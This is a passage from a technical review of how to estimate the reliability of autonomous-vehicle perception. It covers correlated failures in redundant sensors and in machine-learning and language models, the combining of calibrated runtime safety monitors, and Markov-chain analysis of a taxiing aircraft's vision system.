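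Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues have a similar problem. They target a probability per hour and promise a test of 10^5 hours in their introduction, but their calculation refers to 10^5 examples. If an example is one hour, c = 1 requires about 77,000 hours per subsystem. If an example is one decision, and the car makes ten decisions a second as theirs does, the same formula requires about 15 million decisions, or 400 hours. Counting by the hour treats two mistakes as simultaneous even if they occur 40 minutes apart, and counting by the decision treats a five-second mistake as fifty unrelated ones.

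Weast also makes two arithmetic slips. Driving for 10^7 hours at 30 miles an hour covers 300 million miles, not 30 billion, so direct testing would take a hundredth of the miles he suggests. And 10^8 hours between crashes is 2,000 times his human figure of 50,000 hours, not 10,000 times. Neither slip affects his main argument, which depends on independence.

### Why c may not stay constant

If c were a fixed number, the argument would tolerate a good deal of dependence. Even with c = 100, the number of examples would rise only tenfold, because p enters the formula squared. But comparing the definition of c with the formula for correlated failures gives

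c = 1 + ρ(1 − p)/p ≈ 1 + ρ/p

At a fixed correlation, c grows as 1/p. With a correlation of 0.01, c is 2 for subsystems that fail once in 100 cases, 11 for once in 1,000 and 101 for once in 10,000. At p = 1.3 × 10^−5, which was supposed to be enough, c is about 780 and the bound is nearly 800 times the target. To meet the target, each subsystem would have to fail at most once in 60 million cases, so redundancy would reduce the amount of testing required about 17-fold instead of 10,000-fold. If we read Weast's two channels as each having a failure probability of 10^−4 per hour, the same correlation gives a joint failure about once in a million hours, ten times as often as his goal of once in 10^7 hours.

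Whether the correlation stays fixed depends on which failures engineers remove. In the fog example, if they halve the miss rates in all weather, c stays at 81 and the correlation falls by half. If they eliminate the misses in clear weather and leave the miss rates in fog unchanged, c rises to 100 and the correlation rises slightly. The argument of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore holds only if miss rates fall as fast in the shared hard cases as in the easy ones.

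In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) calculated how much test data it would take to show that a car's perception is safer than German drivers. Under their most favourable assumptions, showing this directly takes 1.5 trillion labelled images. Two independent subsystems would reduce this to 52 million, but if the subsystems' failures have a correlation of 0.01, the number is about 37 billion.

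They also point out that somebody has to prove the correlation is low. For redundancy to deliver its full benefit, the correlation must be about as small as p, and showing this takes roughly as many test cases as testing the whole system directly. In the braking example, engineers would have to show that the second detector misses no more than 1 in 1,000 of the pedestrians the camera misses. By the rule of three, this takes 3,000 camera misses without a joint miss, which would take 3 million encounters to collect. Testing the one-in-a-million figure directly also takes 3 million encounters.

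A weaker claim needs much less data to support it. If the second detector catches all of 300 pedestrians that the camera missed, the joint miss rate is probably below 1 in 100,000. Engineers can collect 300 camera misses in only 300,000 encounters. As with a single detector, they need an independent record of the pedestrians to count the misses.

### What different sensors have in common

The physical argument is partly right. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026), a review of faults in cameras, lidar and radar, also describes radar as highly resilient to bad weather and largely immune to poor light. But it describes fog and rain as weakening and scattering lidar's signal, so lidar can miss objects in fog as well as report false ones. That undermines the claim that cameras and lidar make different kinds of mistake.

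Their review also lists causes that can affect several sensors at once. Water and dust on a radar's surface degrade it, and water or dirt can cover a camera lens. Temperature changes can put both lidar and radar out of calibration. Timing errors between sensors affect any system that merges their data. There is little evidence on how often such faults coincide, because most studies examine one sensor or one condition at a time. Possenti and colleagues found that earlier work had considered compound faults only marginally, and that research on radar faults in general was limited.

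Causes that look separate in a fault tree can also be linked. *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (Gansch, Putze et al., 2025) models a perception system with two sensors, using invented but realistic data. One sensor has trouble with small or hidden objects, and the other with dense traffic or distant objects. A fault tree treats these four conditions as independent, but dense traffic also hides objects, so it can impair both sensors at once. According to the fault tree, removing dense traffic would eliminate the system's failures. A model that included the links and allowed for some unexplained failures predicted that failures would become only 3.6 times rarer.

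Even a small overlap in when two detectors fail can make the product of their miss rates far too low. Suppose the camera misses 9% of pedestrians in fog, as before, and the radar and lidar detector misses only 1%. If that detector misses about 0.09% outside fog, its overall miss rate is still 1 in 1,000, and fog accounts for only a tenth of its misses. Both detectors then miss in about 9 of every million encounters, while the product predicts 1.

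### Separate programmers, same mistakes

Software engineers tested the independence assumption long before anyone applied it to neural networks. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately and the system follows the majority. Knight and Leveson tested whether the versions fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) recounts that 27 programmers at two universities worked from one specification for a missile-defence program, without communicating. Knight and Leveson ran the programs on a million random inputs and found significantly more simultaneous failures than independence predicts. A later analysis traced most of these failures to a few kinds of fault, mainly in geometric calculations.

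Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. They combined 23 models with three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 combinations produced a program that passed the original entry test of 200 cases. When these programs were run on a million inputs, at least two failed together on 429 of them, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Most of the faulty programs made the same geometric mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they tested the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest one that contains them. Programs by different agents, in different languages, often failed on exactly the same inputs.

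Voting still helped: single programs failed on 387 inputs on average, and majority votes of three failed on 131. But if failures had been independent, the average for three would have been about 0.3, a reduction of more than a thousandfold instead of threefold. One bad program, with 10,469 failures, also accounted for more than half of the average for single programs. No combination of three failed more than 419 times, because the other two members could outvote the bad program unless they shared its mistake.

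The geometry problem is a single task, but *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern on 224 programming problems with twelve language models. Voting among five programs raised the share of problems solved from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. That percentage fell below 30% when all the programs came from the same model. Changing the programming language or the instructions mattered much less than changing the model.

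### Correlated errors in neural networks

Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of small networks to classify images of handwritten letters or CIFAR-10 photographs, then measured the correlation between their errors. When both networks had the same training data, the correlation was 0.71 on letters and about 0.74 on photographs. With separate training data, it was about 0.58 on letters and 0.65 on photographs. Different network designs and starting weights made almost no difference.

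The lower correlation did not reduce joint failures, because the networks trained on separate data were also less accurate. The formula for correlated failures gives a joint failure rate of about 6.5% on letters, whether or not the networks shared training data. On photographs, the rate was about 22% with shared data and about 26% with separate data.

Gottschalk and colleagues also tried to reduce the correlation between the two networks' errors by penalising each network for favouring the other's wrong answers. A mild penalty on the letters task raised the pair's combined accuracy by almost one percentage point, from about 93.5%. A very strong penalty brought the correlation below 0.3 but reduced the networks' average accuracy from 91% to 72%.

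They also sorted the images into eight equal groups by how uncertain the two networks were, to test whether errors were independent among images of similar difficulty. The errors were still correlated, at about 0.25 in the most uncertain group and close to 1 in the most confident groups. When both networks were confident and one was wrong, the other was almost always wrong too. Mislabelled images may explain part of this, because two networks that gave the same correct answer would both be counted as wrong. Even so, high confidence from two networks is poor evidence against a shared mistake.

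Giving the networks different views helped more. Five networks looked at three-dimensional digits from different angles, and the average correlation between their errors was about 0.25. All five were wrong on about 3% of digits, compared with about 0.1% if their errors had been independent. These were toy problems with error rates of 18% to 30%, and different viewing angles are a weak stand-in for different kinds of sensor, as Gottschalk and colleagues acknowledge. The results show that separate training is no reason to assume the correlation between a camera detector and a radar detector is near zero, but they do not give the correlation for detectors that each miss 1 in 1,000.

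### Shared errors among language models

Researchers have much more data on language models, because public leaderboards record hundreds of models' answers to the same questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares pairs of models on questions that both answered wrongly. On one leaderboard with 71 models, the two chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, when chance would give 33%. On another with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, but a Google model and one from the firm Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

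More accurate models also agreed more in their errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and size. This is some evidence against a constant c, because it suggests that the errors that remain as models improve are disproportionately shared. However, the study measured how alike two wrong answers are, while the correlation in the formula depends on how often two models go wrong on the same question.

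*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. All 15 were wrong on 1.6% of questions. If their errors had been independent, all 15 would have been wrong on only 0.003% of questions, even if each model had been right only half the time.

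Correlation also limits what a large group of models can add. The average of N equally correlated estimates is only as precise as the average of

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones, a formula that *Hidden Clones* (2026) credits to the statistician Leslie Kish. However large N becomes, the result never exceeds 1/ρ. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models estimated unknown quantities, and the errors of different models had a correlation of 0.591. Thirty such estimates were worth 1.65 independent ones. Once the average error on each question was subtracted, the remaining errors of two estimates in a team were almost uncorrelated, between −0.010 and 0.032. This matches the model of Eckhardt and Lee, in which failures are independent within a situation and coincide because some situations are harder.

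*Model Capability Dominates* (2026) tried to vary a model's errors by giving it a different reasoning strategy for each attempt at a mathematics problem, but this failed. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that, under one standard statistical model of correlated errors, some error remains however many models are used, even when their answers are combined in the best possible way.

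The formula for the effective number applies to averages, so an engineer should not use the effective number as an exponent in a fault tree. With the correlation of 0.08 from the fog example, two detectors count as 1.85 independent ones. Raising each detector's miss rate of 0.001 to the power 1.85 gives about 3 in a million, but the true joint miss rate is 81 in a million.

### From one video frame to the next

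Dependence also arises within a single detector, because a car sees each pedestrian in many successive frames. Weast asks whether missing an object in one of 60 frames should count as a failure. Usually it should not, since the car can brake a fraction of a second later. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that missing a distant car for 100 milliseconds barely affects the ride, though their paper omits the calculation for several frames.

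Multiplying per-frame miss rates can greatly understate the chance that a detector misses a pedestrian in every frame, because the misses may be correlated. Suppose a detector misses 10% of pedestrians in each frame and has ten frames in which to find one. If the misses are independent, the probability that it misses the pedestrian in all ten is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion. Now suppose that it never detects 1% of pedestrians, perhaps because they wear dark clothes against a dark wall, and that it misses the others in 9.1% of frames at random. The miss rate per frame is still 10%, and the correlation between frames is only 0.09, but the detector misses 1 in 100 pedestrians in all ten frames, which is a hundred million times the rate found by multiplying. SMIRK's requirement for sequences of five images avoids this problem, because engineers can check it by counting sequences instead of multiplying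 rates.

The same dependence makes repeated frames less informative in a test. With a correlation of 0.9, 30 frames of one pedestrian provide about as much information as 1.1 independent frames. Gottschalk and colleagues therefore count frames by distance travelled. They assume that images less than a metre apart are strongly correlated and little correlation remains after ten metres. This assumption is reasonable for the position of a pedestrian or a parked car, but not for fog, which can last for a whole trip.

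Even weak correlation between frames from the same trip can substantially raise the upper limit on the error rate. Suppose engineers collect 30,000 well-spaced frames without an error, 100 from each of 300 trips, and the correlation between frames of the same trip is 0.05. Each trip is then worth about 17 independent frames, and the whole set about 5,000. By the rule of three, the upper limit on the error rate is about 0.0006, instead of the 0.0001 it would be if all the frames were independent. To lower the limit much further, the engineers would need more trips, because each trip can never be worth more than 20 independent frames, however many frames they collect from it.

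## Does combining calibrated monitors give a calibrated estimate for the system?

An autonomous vehicle may carry several monitors, each of which estimates the probability that one condition for safe operation holds. Even if every monitor is perfectly calibrated, engineers cannot tell from the scores alone how likely the conditions are to hold together. Suppose two monitors each give a score of 0.9 on all of 100 missions, and each condition holds on 90 of them:

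| How the violations are related | Both hold | Only the first holds | Only the second holds | Neither holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They never coincide | 80 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| They are independent | 81 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| They always coincide | 90 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

If the vehicle needs both conditions, the product of the scores, 0.81, is slightly too high in the first row, exact in the second and too low in the third. If one condition is enough, as with redundant sensors, the vehicle is in danger only when neither holds. Multiplying the probabilities that each condition fails then predicts 1 dangerous mission in 100, but the true number can be anywhere from 0 to 10 (the Fréchet bounds). Developers who multiply a language-model agent's confidence over many steps face the same problem.

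*Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues) gives the example of an underwater vehicle whose sonar image blurs in murky water. Its obstacle detector may then miss a real obstacle, report a false one and misjudge distances, so several conditions can fail at once.

Multiplying does work if, given both scores, the two events are independent and neither score carries extra information about the other monitor's event. Then

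P(both hold | m₁, m₂) = m₁ × m₂

for scores m₁ and m₂. The same holds on average over all cases with the same product, so the product is itself a calibrated score.

### From verified assumptions to confidence in safety

*Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) presents a framework for combining such scores. Engineers first verify the system, using software to prove that every behaviour of a mathematical model is safe under stated assumptions, such as limits on sensor error. They then build a monitor for each assumption, calibrate its score with Platt scaling, and combine the scores according to the logical formula that links the assumptions to safety.

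The formula can depend on the situation. For the underwater vehicle, missed obstacles matter only while the detector reports no obstacle, and false detections and distance errors matter only while it reports one. (The formula printed in the earlier position paper swaps missed and false detections, but its text is correct.) Leaving out irrelevant assumptions keeps the combined confidence from being needlessly low.

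The product rule lets separate teams develop and calibrate their monitors without collecting joint data, but it relies on conditions that only joint data could confirm.

### The error bound for the product

For two assumptions that must both hold, Ruchkin and colleagues prove a bound on the expected calibration error (ECE) of the product:

ECE ≤ the larger of 4e₁e₂ and s₁s₂ + e₁ + e₂ + e₁e₂

Here e₁ and e₂ are the monitors' maximum calibration errors, meaning the largest gap between score and frequency at any score, and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of their scores. The proof needs these conditions:

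- Among cases with the same product, the two assumptions hold or fail independently.
- Once a monitor's own score is known, the product adds no information about its assumption.
- Each monitor's score varies no more among cases with the same product than it does overall.

With maximum errors of 0.05 and standard deviations of 0.2, the bound is 0.04 + 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.0025 = 0.1425. With perfectly calibrated monitors, it is still 0.04, because the proof requires the assumptions to be independent given the product of the scores rather than given both scores. Suppose a product of 0.36 comes equally often from scores of 0.9 and 0.4 and from scores of 0.4 and 0.9. Each assumption holds in 65% of these cases. Under the proof's condition, both hold in 0.65 × 0.65, or about 42%, of cases. If the assumptions are independent given the separate scores, both hold in 36%.

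Ruchkin and colleagues write that assuming independence is conservative unless violations share a cause. But for a system that needs both assumptions to hold, the table of missions shows that a shared cause makes the product too low, and therefore conservative. The warning about shared causes does apply to redundant parts.

The bound is also loose. Based on the monitors' measured maximum errors in the two case studies below, it is at least 0.53 for one system and 0.86 for the other, while the product's measured errors for the combined assumptions were 0.087 and 0.109. The bound can guarantee an error below one in a million only if the two maximum errors add up to less than that.

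### An error measure that counts only overconfidence

ECE treats too much and too little confidence alike. Ruchkin and colleagues therefore introduce the conservative calibration error (CCE), which is the largest amount by which a score exceeds the true probability:

CCE = maximum over p of [p − P(assumption holds | score = p)]

If CCE is zero or negative, the monitor is not overconfident at any score. Avoiding overconfidence matters for safety because a missed alarm usually does more harm than a false one. CCE alone is not enough to judge a monitor, because a monitor that always gives a score of 0 is perfectly conservative but useless.

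A product of x requires both scores to be at least x. Under the two independence conditions above, it follows that

P(both hold | product = x) ≥ (x − e₁)(x − e₂)

whenever x is larger than both errors. With perfect monitors the limit is x², so a product of 0.5 could correspond to a true probability of only 0.25. High scores are safer to use: at 0.999, the true failure probability is at most about 0.002, twice what the score implies. But if each monitor has a maximum error of 0.01, the limit rises to 2.2%, or 22 times what the score implies.

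A CCE bound for the assumptions carries over to actual safety. The verification guarantees safety whenever the assumptions hold, so the system is at least as likely to be safe as the assumptions are to hold. An ECE bound does not carry over as easily, because a system can stay safe after an assumption fails. In the case studies, one system stayed safe in 18% of the cases where an assumption failed, and the other in 6%.

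### A car on a hill and a vehicle under water

The first case study simulates an underpowered car that has to reach a hilltop within 110 steps by first rolling up the opposite slope. One monitor estimates whether the starting position and sensor errors fall within the verified range, and the other checks whether the car moves as the model predicts. The second simulates an underwater vehicle that has to stay between 10 and 50 metres from a pipeline for the next 30 seconds. In a third of its runs, a fin could get stuck. Ruchkin and colleagues collected 2,002 runs of the car and 194 of the underwater vehicle. They repeatedly tuned the monitors on half the data and tested them on the rest.

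They compared the product with its square, with an average that gives steadier monitors more weight, and with two methods that learn from joint data, logistic regression and a Bayesian estimate. The table shows average errors against actual safety:

| Method | Car, ECE | Car, CCE | Underwater vehicle, ECE | Underwater vehicle, CCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First monitor alone | 0.285 | 0.456 | 0.111 | 0.316 |
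| Second monitor alone | 0.241 | 0.436 | 0.239 | 0.317 |
| Product | 0.129 | 0.180 | 0.107 | 0.184 |
| Squared product | 0.213 | 0.175 | 0.239 | −0.044 |
| Weighted average | 0.223 | 0.467 | 0.188 | 0.417 |
| Logistic regression | 0.129 | −0.018 | 0.079 | 0.143 |
| Bayesian estimate | 0.328 | 0.572 | 0.140 | 0.220 |

For the car, the product roughly halved the error. For the underwater vehicle, it showed no clear improvement over the first monitor, since their errors differed by only 0.004 and the standard deviation between tests was 0.03 to 0.04. The comparison also favors the product, because each single monitor was built to predict one assumption, not safety. The car's first monitor, the better calibrated of the two, had an ECE of only 0.021 for its own assumption, which is lower than the product's ECE for safety.

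The weighted average did badly, as the theory predicts. If one assumption certainly holds and the other certainly fails, an equal average gives 0.5 when the right answer is 0. Logistic regression had the lowest ECE on the underwater vehicle and tied with the product on the car. The Bayesian estimate was the worst calibrated on the car but was the best at telling safe from unsafe moments on the underwater vehicle, with an AUROC of 0.917 compared with 0.821 for the product.

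Ruchkin and colleagues also tried to make the scores more conservative by penalising overconfidence more heavily during calibration. For the underwater vehicle, the product's CCE fell to −0.08, but its ECE nearly tripled to 0.31. For the car, the product's CCE barely changed, because the second monitor became more overconfident at scores above 0.9, where caution matters most. The researchers suggest using such scores as an early warning, not to make the final decision about safety.

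That is a fair reading of the numbers. An error of about 0.1 is tolerable for an alarm, because a fall in the score from 0.9 to 0.4 is still informative even if both figures are off by 0.1. Engineers can also count how often a given threshold catches unsafe runs. But the error is too large to support a claim that the risk is one in a million, because it is about 100,000 times that risk. There are also too few runs to support such a claim. Even if none of the 194 underwater runs had failed, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the failure rate at about 1.5%.

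### Estimating safety from the state of the whole system

In *Conservative Safety Monitors of Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (Cleaveland, Sokolsky and colleagues, 2023), members of the same group avoid multiplying monitor scores. They estimate the state of the system and average over what could happen from there:

P(safe) = Σ P(state) × P(safe from that state)

The example is a pair of simulated water tanks that must not empty or overflow in the next ten steps. Before operation, software calculated a cautious probability of safety for each of 51,005 starting situations, which took about 24 hours. During operation, a filter estimates how likely each water level is, and the monitor looks up the matching probabilities and averages them.

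Cleaveland and colleagues prove that the resulting estimate never overstates safety if the model is conservative, the filter is calibrated, and the monitor's estimate gives no further information about safety once the true state is known. Their definition of a calibrated filter covers the probability of each state separately, but the proof requires that whenever the filter gives a particular distribution over states, the states occur in those proportions.

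In 500 trials, 74 of which ended in a failure, the monitor had an ECE of 0.0025. Counting only the bins in which it was overconfident, the average error was 0.0009. Using only the filter's best guess of the water levels raised the ECE to 0.0157. These errors are much smaller than those in the earlier case studies, though 0.0009 is still 900 times one in a million. The filter also worked with simple sensor noise of known size, and Cleaveland and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove that a model of camera-based perception is conservative.

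*A modular risk concept for complex systems* (2025) recommends the same general approach, in which engineers carry subsystem uncertainties up to the system level in a system model rather than in the safety case's written argument.

Another option is to calibrate the combined result instead of the separate scores. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) compares calibrating before and after combining for questions such as "did the robot keep enough distance over the last 16 steps?" One monitor estimates the distance at each step, subtracts a margin for error and takes the smallest value. The other estimates the smallest value directly and subtracts a margin from that. Both use conformal prediction to choose margins that are large enough 90% of the time.

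In a simulated pedestrian crossing, calibrating each step before combining them worked better over a very short period, needing a margin of 0.21 compared with 0.33 for calibrating the combined result. Over 16 steps, the step-by-step monitor needed a margin of 2.25 because it had to cover the worst error at any step, while the combined-result monitor needed only 0.56. The smaller margin allowed the combined-result monitor to certify 87% of moments as safe instead of 60%. It also did better on real driving data from Waymo at every length tested. But the step-by-step monitor did better when Hoxha and colleagues required the margin to hold throughout an episode. Over 16 steps of the Waymo data, it needed a margin of 4.27, compared with 8.78 for the combined-result monitor. Calibrating the combined result is therefore not always better, and with either method, a margin that fails up to 10% of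 the time cannot establish a very low probability of failure.

### Passing uncertainty from one component to the next

Groß and colleagues describe how a system can act on a component's uncertainty while it runs. In their simulation, one vehicle follows another and a learned component estimates how well the leader's tyres grip the road. If the estimate is too low, the leader can brake harder than expected and the follower may be too close. In one design, a supervisor accepts the estimate if the probability of this error is below a limit, and otherwise substitutes the worst case. In the other, a margin selector receives the full distribution of possible values and picks one high enough to meet the limit. Either design can adapt the limit to the situation, and in the simulation it was 0.00001 with a driver supervising and 0.000001 without.

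With a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, always assuming the worst case required an average gap of 14.67 metres. The supervisor with a fixed limit reduced the gap to 12.65 metres, and the margin selector with an adaptive limit reduced it to 10.36 metres. These gains depend on the component's errors following a bell curve of known width. A limit of one in a million then corresponds to a margin of 4.75 standard deviations. If the errors are three times as widely spread in 1 of 1,000 situations, the same margin fails about 57 times as often as the limit allows.

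Groß and colleagues suggest dividing the permitted probability among the estimates when several are uncertain. As with any OR gate, this is safe however the errors are related. But it can make the gap larger than necessary, so they also consider combining the uncertainties and applying one limit to the calculated distance. That requires knowing how the errors are related. They leave this unresolved, as well as how errors depend on each other over time. At ten estimates a second, a limit of one in a million per estimate allows up to a 3.6% chance of at least one dangerous error in any given hour.

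*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) converts a fault tree for automated valet parking into a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each event has a table of probabilities that depend on the events leading to it. An AND gate becomes the product of its inputs' probabilities. Observations such as rain, lighting and speed update the probabilities as the car drives.

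Converting the gates leaves the independence assumption in place, so the network improves on the fault tree only if it also includes shared causes, such as the fog that impaired both detectors in the braking example. Its risk estimate can then also rise when the car detects fog.

The result also depends on the numbers in the tables, which initially come largely from experts. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance take one of the other inputs from the share of the dataset that shows relevant scenarios. If that share is 5%, the input has the same value whether the dataset contains fifty such images or fifty thousand. Another input comes from Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network repeatedly with random parts switched off and measures how much the outputs vary. Like disagreement within an ensemble, that variation is not an error rate.

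### When a better component makes the system worse

Replacing a component with a more accurate one can make the whole system less accurate. In *Fixes That Fail*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) call this a self-defeating improvement if it persists after the components that depend on the new one are retrained. They tested a system that estimates depth from a pair of cameras and passes the result to detectors for cars and pedestrians. A new depth model reduced the average error in disparity, the shift of an object between the two images, from 1.28 to 1.21. But with one type of detector, the score fell from 39.9 to 38.8 out of 100 for cars and from 34.4 to 27.6 for pedestrians.

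The new depth model was better for nearby objects but worse for distant ones, and most cars were far away. Distance doesn't explain the pedestrian result in the same way, because the test included only pedestrians within 20 metres. Wu and colleagues suspected that noisier data on distant pedestrians had disrupted the detector's training. When they trained it only on nearby pedestrians, the new depth model raised its score from 30.5 to 34.2.

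Improving one component can also make it miss the same cases as another. Suppose a camera and a radar each miss 10 of 1,000 pedestrians but never the same ones, so the system misses nobody. A new camera network misses only 5, but the radar misses those 5 too. A fault tree that multiplies the miss rates would show the risk falling by half, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000, but the system now misses 1 pedestrian in 200. Engineers would have to count the joint misses again after the update to find this out.

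## How can measured perception errors be put into a model of the whole system?

Engineers can test the network in each situation the system can be in, count how often it gives each answer there, and put those frequencies, instead of the network's scores, into a model of the system. The model has to include feedback, which an ordinary fault tree leaves out. A perception error changes what the system does next, and that changes what the camera sees.

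### From test images to probabilities

TaxiNet is a neural network in an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway. It estimates from each camera image how far the aircraft is from the line and which way it is pointing. A controller then steers left, right or straight ahead. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, calculated how likely the aircraft is to leave the taxiway. They divided position into five bands (centre, left, far left, right and far right) and heading into three. The far bands cover 4.8 to 8 metres from the line, and beyond 8 metres the aircraft is off the taxiway.

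They ran the network on 11,108 images with known positions and headings. For heading, the confusion matrix, which sets true states against the network's answers, looks like this:

| True heading | Images | Read as straight | Read as left | Read as right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 7,035 | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 |
| Left | 2,101 | 91 | 2,010 | 0 |
| Right | 1,972 | 744 | 211 | 1,017 |

Dividing each count by its row total gives the probability of each answer in each true state. When the aircraft is pointing straight, the network classifies it correctly with probability 4,748/7,035 = 0.675, as pointing left with probability 0.304, and as pointing right with probability 0.021.

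These probabilities give the chance of each answer for a given true state, which is what a model of the system needs. Unlike confidence scores, they do not depend on how common each state is.

### Three steps to the edge

The measured frequencies go into a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the present one. At each step, the chain draws a position reading and a heading reading at random according to those frequencies, applies the controller's fixed rule, and moves the aircraft. The program PRISM then calculates the probability of reaching an error state within a given number of steps.

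For a few steps, the calculation is short enough to do by hand. Take an aircraft that starts on the centre line, pointing straight. The controller wrongly turns it right if the network reads it as centred and pointing left, or as left of centre and not pointing right:

0.842 × 0.304 + 0.010 × 0.979 = 0.266

The aircraft will leave the taxiway on the right only if it then makes two more wrong moves. The last column of the table applies if a run-time guard rejects doubtful images.

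| Where the aircraft is | Wrong move | Probability | With the guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centred, pointing straight | Turns right | 0.266 | 0.237 |
| Right of centre, pointing right | Keeps going | 0.199 | 0.149 |
| Far right, pointing right | Keeps going | 0.172 | 0.111 |
| All three in a row | Leaves the taxiway | 0.0091 | 0.0039 |

Leaving on the left adds less than 0.01 percentage points, so the aircraft has about a 0.9% chance of leaving the taxiway within three moves, even though the network misreads the heading in 30% of images. Most single errors do no harm because the controller corrects them at the next step. The study's other hazard, turning more than 35 degrees away from the line, has a probability of about 1.7% over the same three moves.

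Engineers can also use the chain to estimate how much an improvement to the network would reduce risk. If the network never classified an aircraft pointing straight as pointing left, the chance of leaving the taxiway within three moves would fall from 0.9% to about 0.04%.

The guard rejects an image if values inside the network match patterns that, in a separate set of 5,554 images, always came with errors of more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. Of the 11,108 images, 82.1% pass. The network reads the heading correctly in 76% of these, compared with 70% of all images. The gain is modest, but the aircraft leaves the taxiway only after several errors in a row, so the gains at each step multiply. The probability of leaving falls to 0.89 × 0.75 × 0.65, or about 43%, of its value without the guard.

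When an image fails the check, the system takes another, and it gives up after ten failures in a row. In the chain, the probability of that is 0.179^10, or about 3 in 100 million. This figure is credible only if each image passes or fails independently of the earlier ones. If dirt on the lens made every image fail on one trip in 1,000, the system would give up on at least one trip in 1,000.

### What the chain takes for granted

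Păsăreanu and colleagues explicitly assume that the distribution of images does not change and that the test images are independent draws from it. The chain also draws new errors at every step, as if each image were unrelated to the one before. If one lasting condition, such as poor light, caused all three wrong moves, the probability of leaving the taxiway could be as high as 17%, the smallest of the three separate probabilities.

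Another simplification is to treat position errors and heading errors as independent. When the aircraft is on the far right and pointing right, it keeps going if the network classifies it as centred and straight, or as right of centre and pointing left. Assuming independence, the probability of this is 0.172. With the same separate error rates, the true probability could be anywhere from 0 to 0.347, depending on which misclassifications occur together. Counting position and heading together would avoid this assumption, but it would spread the same images over 15 states. Images are already scarce near the edges, with 398 from the far left and 629 from the far right, compared with 4,084 from the centre.

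Errors that never occurred in the test have a probability of zero in the chain. In 2,101 images of an aircraft pointing left, the network never read it as pointing right. By the rule of three, the true probability could still be about 0.14%. For an aircraft that is left of centre and pointing left, the chain gives a 0.004% chance of turning too far left at the next move. With the unseen error at 0.14%, the chance would be about 0.09%, more than twenty times as high. This hardly changes the total for TaxiNet, because most of it comes from errors on the right. But in a system with a target of one failure in a million, an unseen error could contribute the most to the total.

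To allow for the limited number of images, Păsăreanu and colleagues used a second program, FACT, which turns the counts into a confidence interval for the final probability. PRISM took less than a tenth of a second to analyse 30 time steps, but FACT could not get beyond four steps, which include three moves, within two hours. The researchers had to leave out the errors with zero counts to get even that far. For one of the hazards, they compared the intervals with and without those errors over a shorter period and found them almost the same.

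### Separate chains for bright and dark

Giving each lasting condition, such as lighting, its own chain removes some of the dependence between steps. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, sorted the TaxiNet images by lighting. The network read the heading correctly in 91.25% of bright images and 53.87% of dark ones. When the aircraft was centred and straight in the dark, the network read it as centred but pointing left 621 times and gave the right answer 499 times. In bright light, it made the same error 44 times and was right 964 times.

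They counted position and heading together and calculated the probability of an error over 40 steps. The figures are for the worst starting conditions that still give the aircraft at least a 90% chance of starting centred and straight.

| Lighting | Probability of an error |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 0.030 |
| Bright, then dark | 0.323 |
| Dark, then bright | 0.368 |
| Dark throughout | 0.551 |
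| All images pooled | 0.307 |

The pooled chain redraws the lighting at every step. Its estimate is ten times too high for a bright trip and little more than half the correct figure for a dark one. It is closer to the average over all trips. The accuracy figures imply that about 43% of the images were bright, and if the same share of trips were bright throughout and the rest dark, that average would be about 0.33.

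Often nobody knows in advance which conditions will follow which. Watson and colleagues prove a bound for this case. Suppose that, from any starting conditions in some allowed set, each scenario causes an error with probability at most ε and otherwise leaves the system within the allowed set. Then for k scenarios in any order,

P(error) ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)^k

For TaxiNet, they could show this with ε = 0.306 for any mixture of bright and dark periods, each 20 steps long. This limits the error probability to 52% after two periods and 84% after five. In bright light alone, ε can be 0.01, which gives a limit of 9.6% after ten periods. They advise taking the high error probabilities "with a grain of salt" because the model of the aircraft is so coarse.

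The method needs a list of conditions and test data for each one. It also treats lighting as either bright or dark, and Watson and colleagues leave gradual changes, such as dusk, to future work.

### Ranges instead of single probabilities

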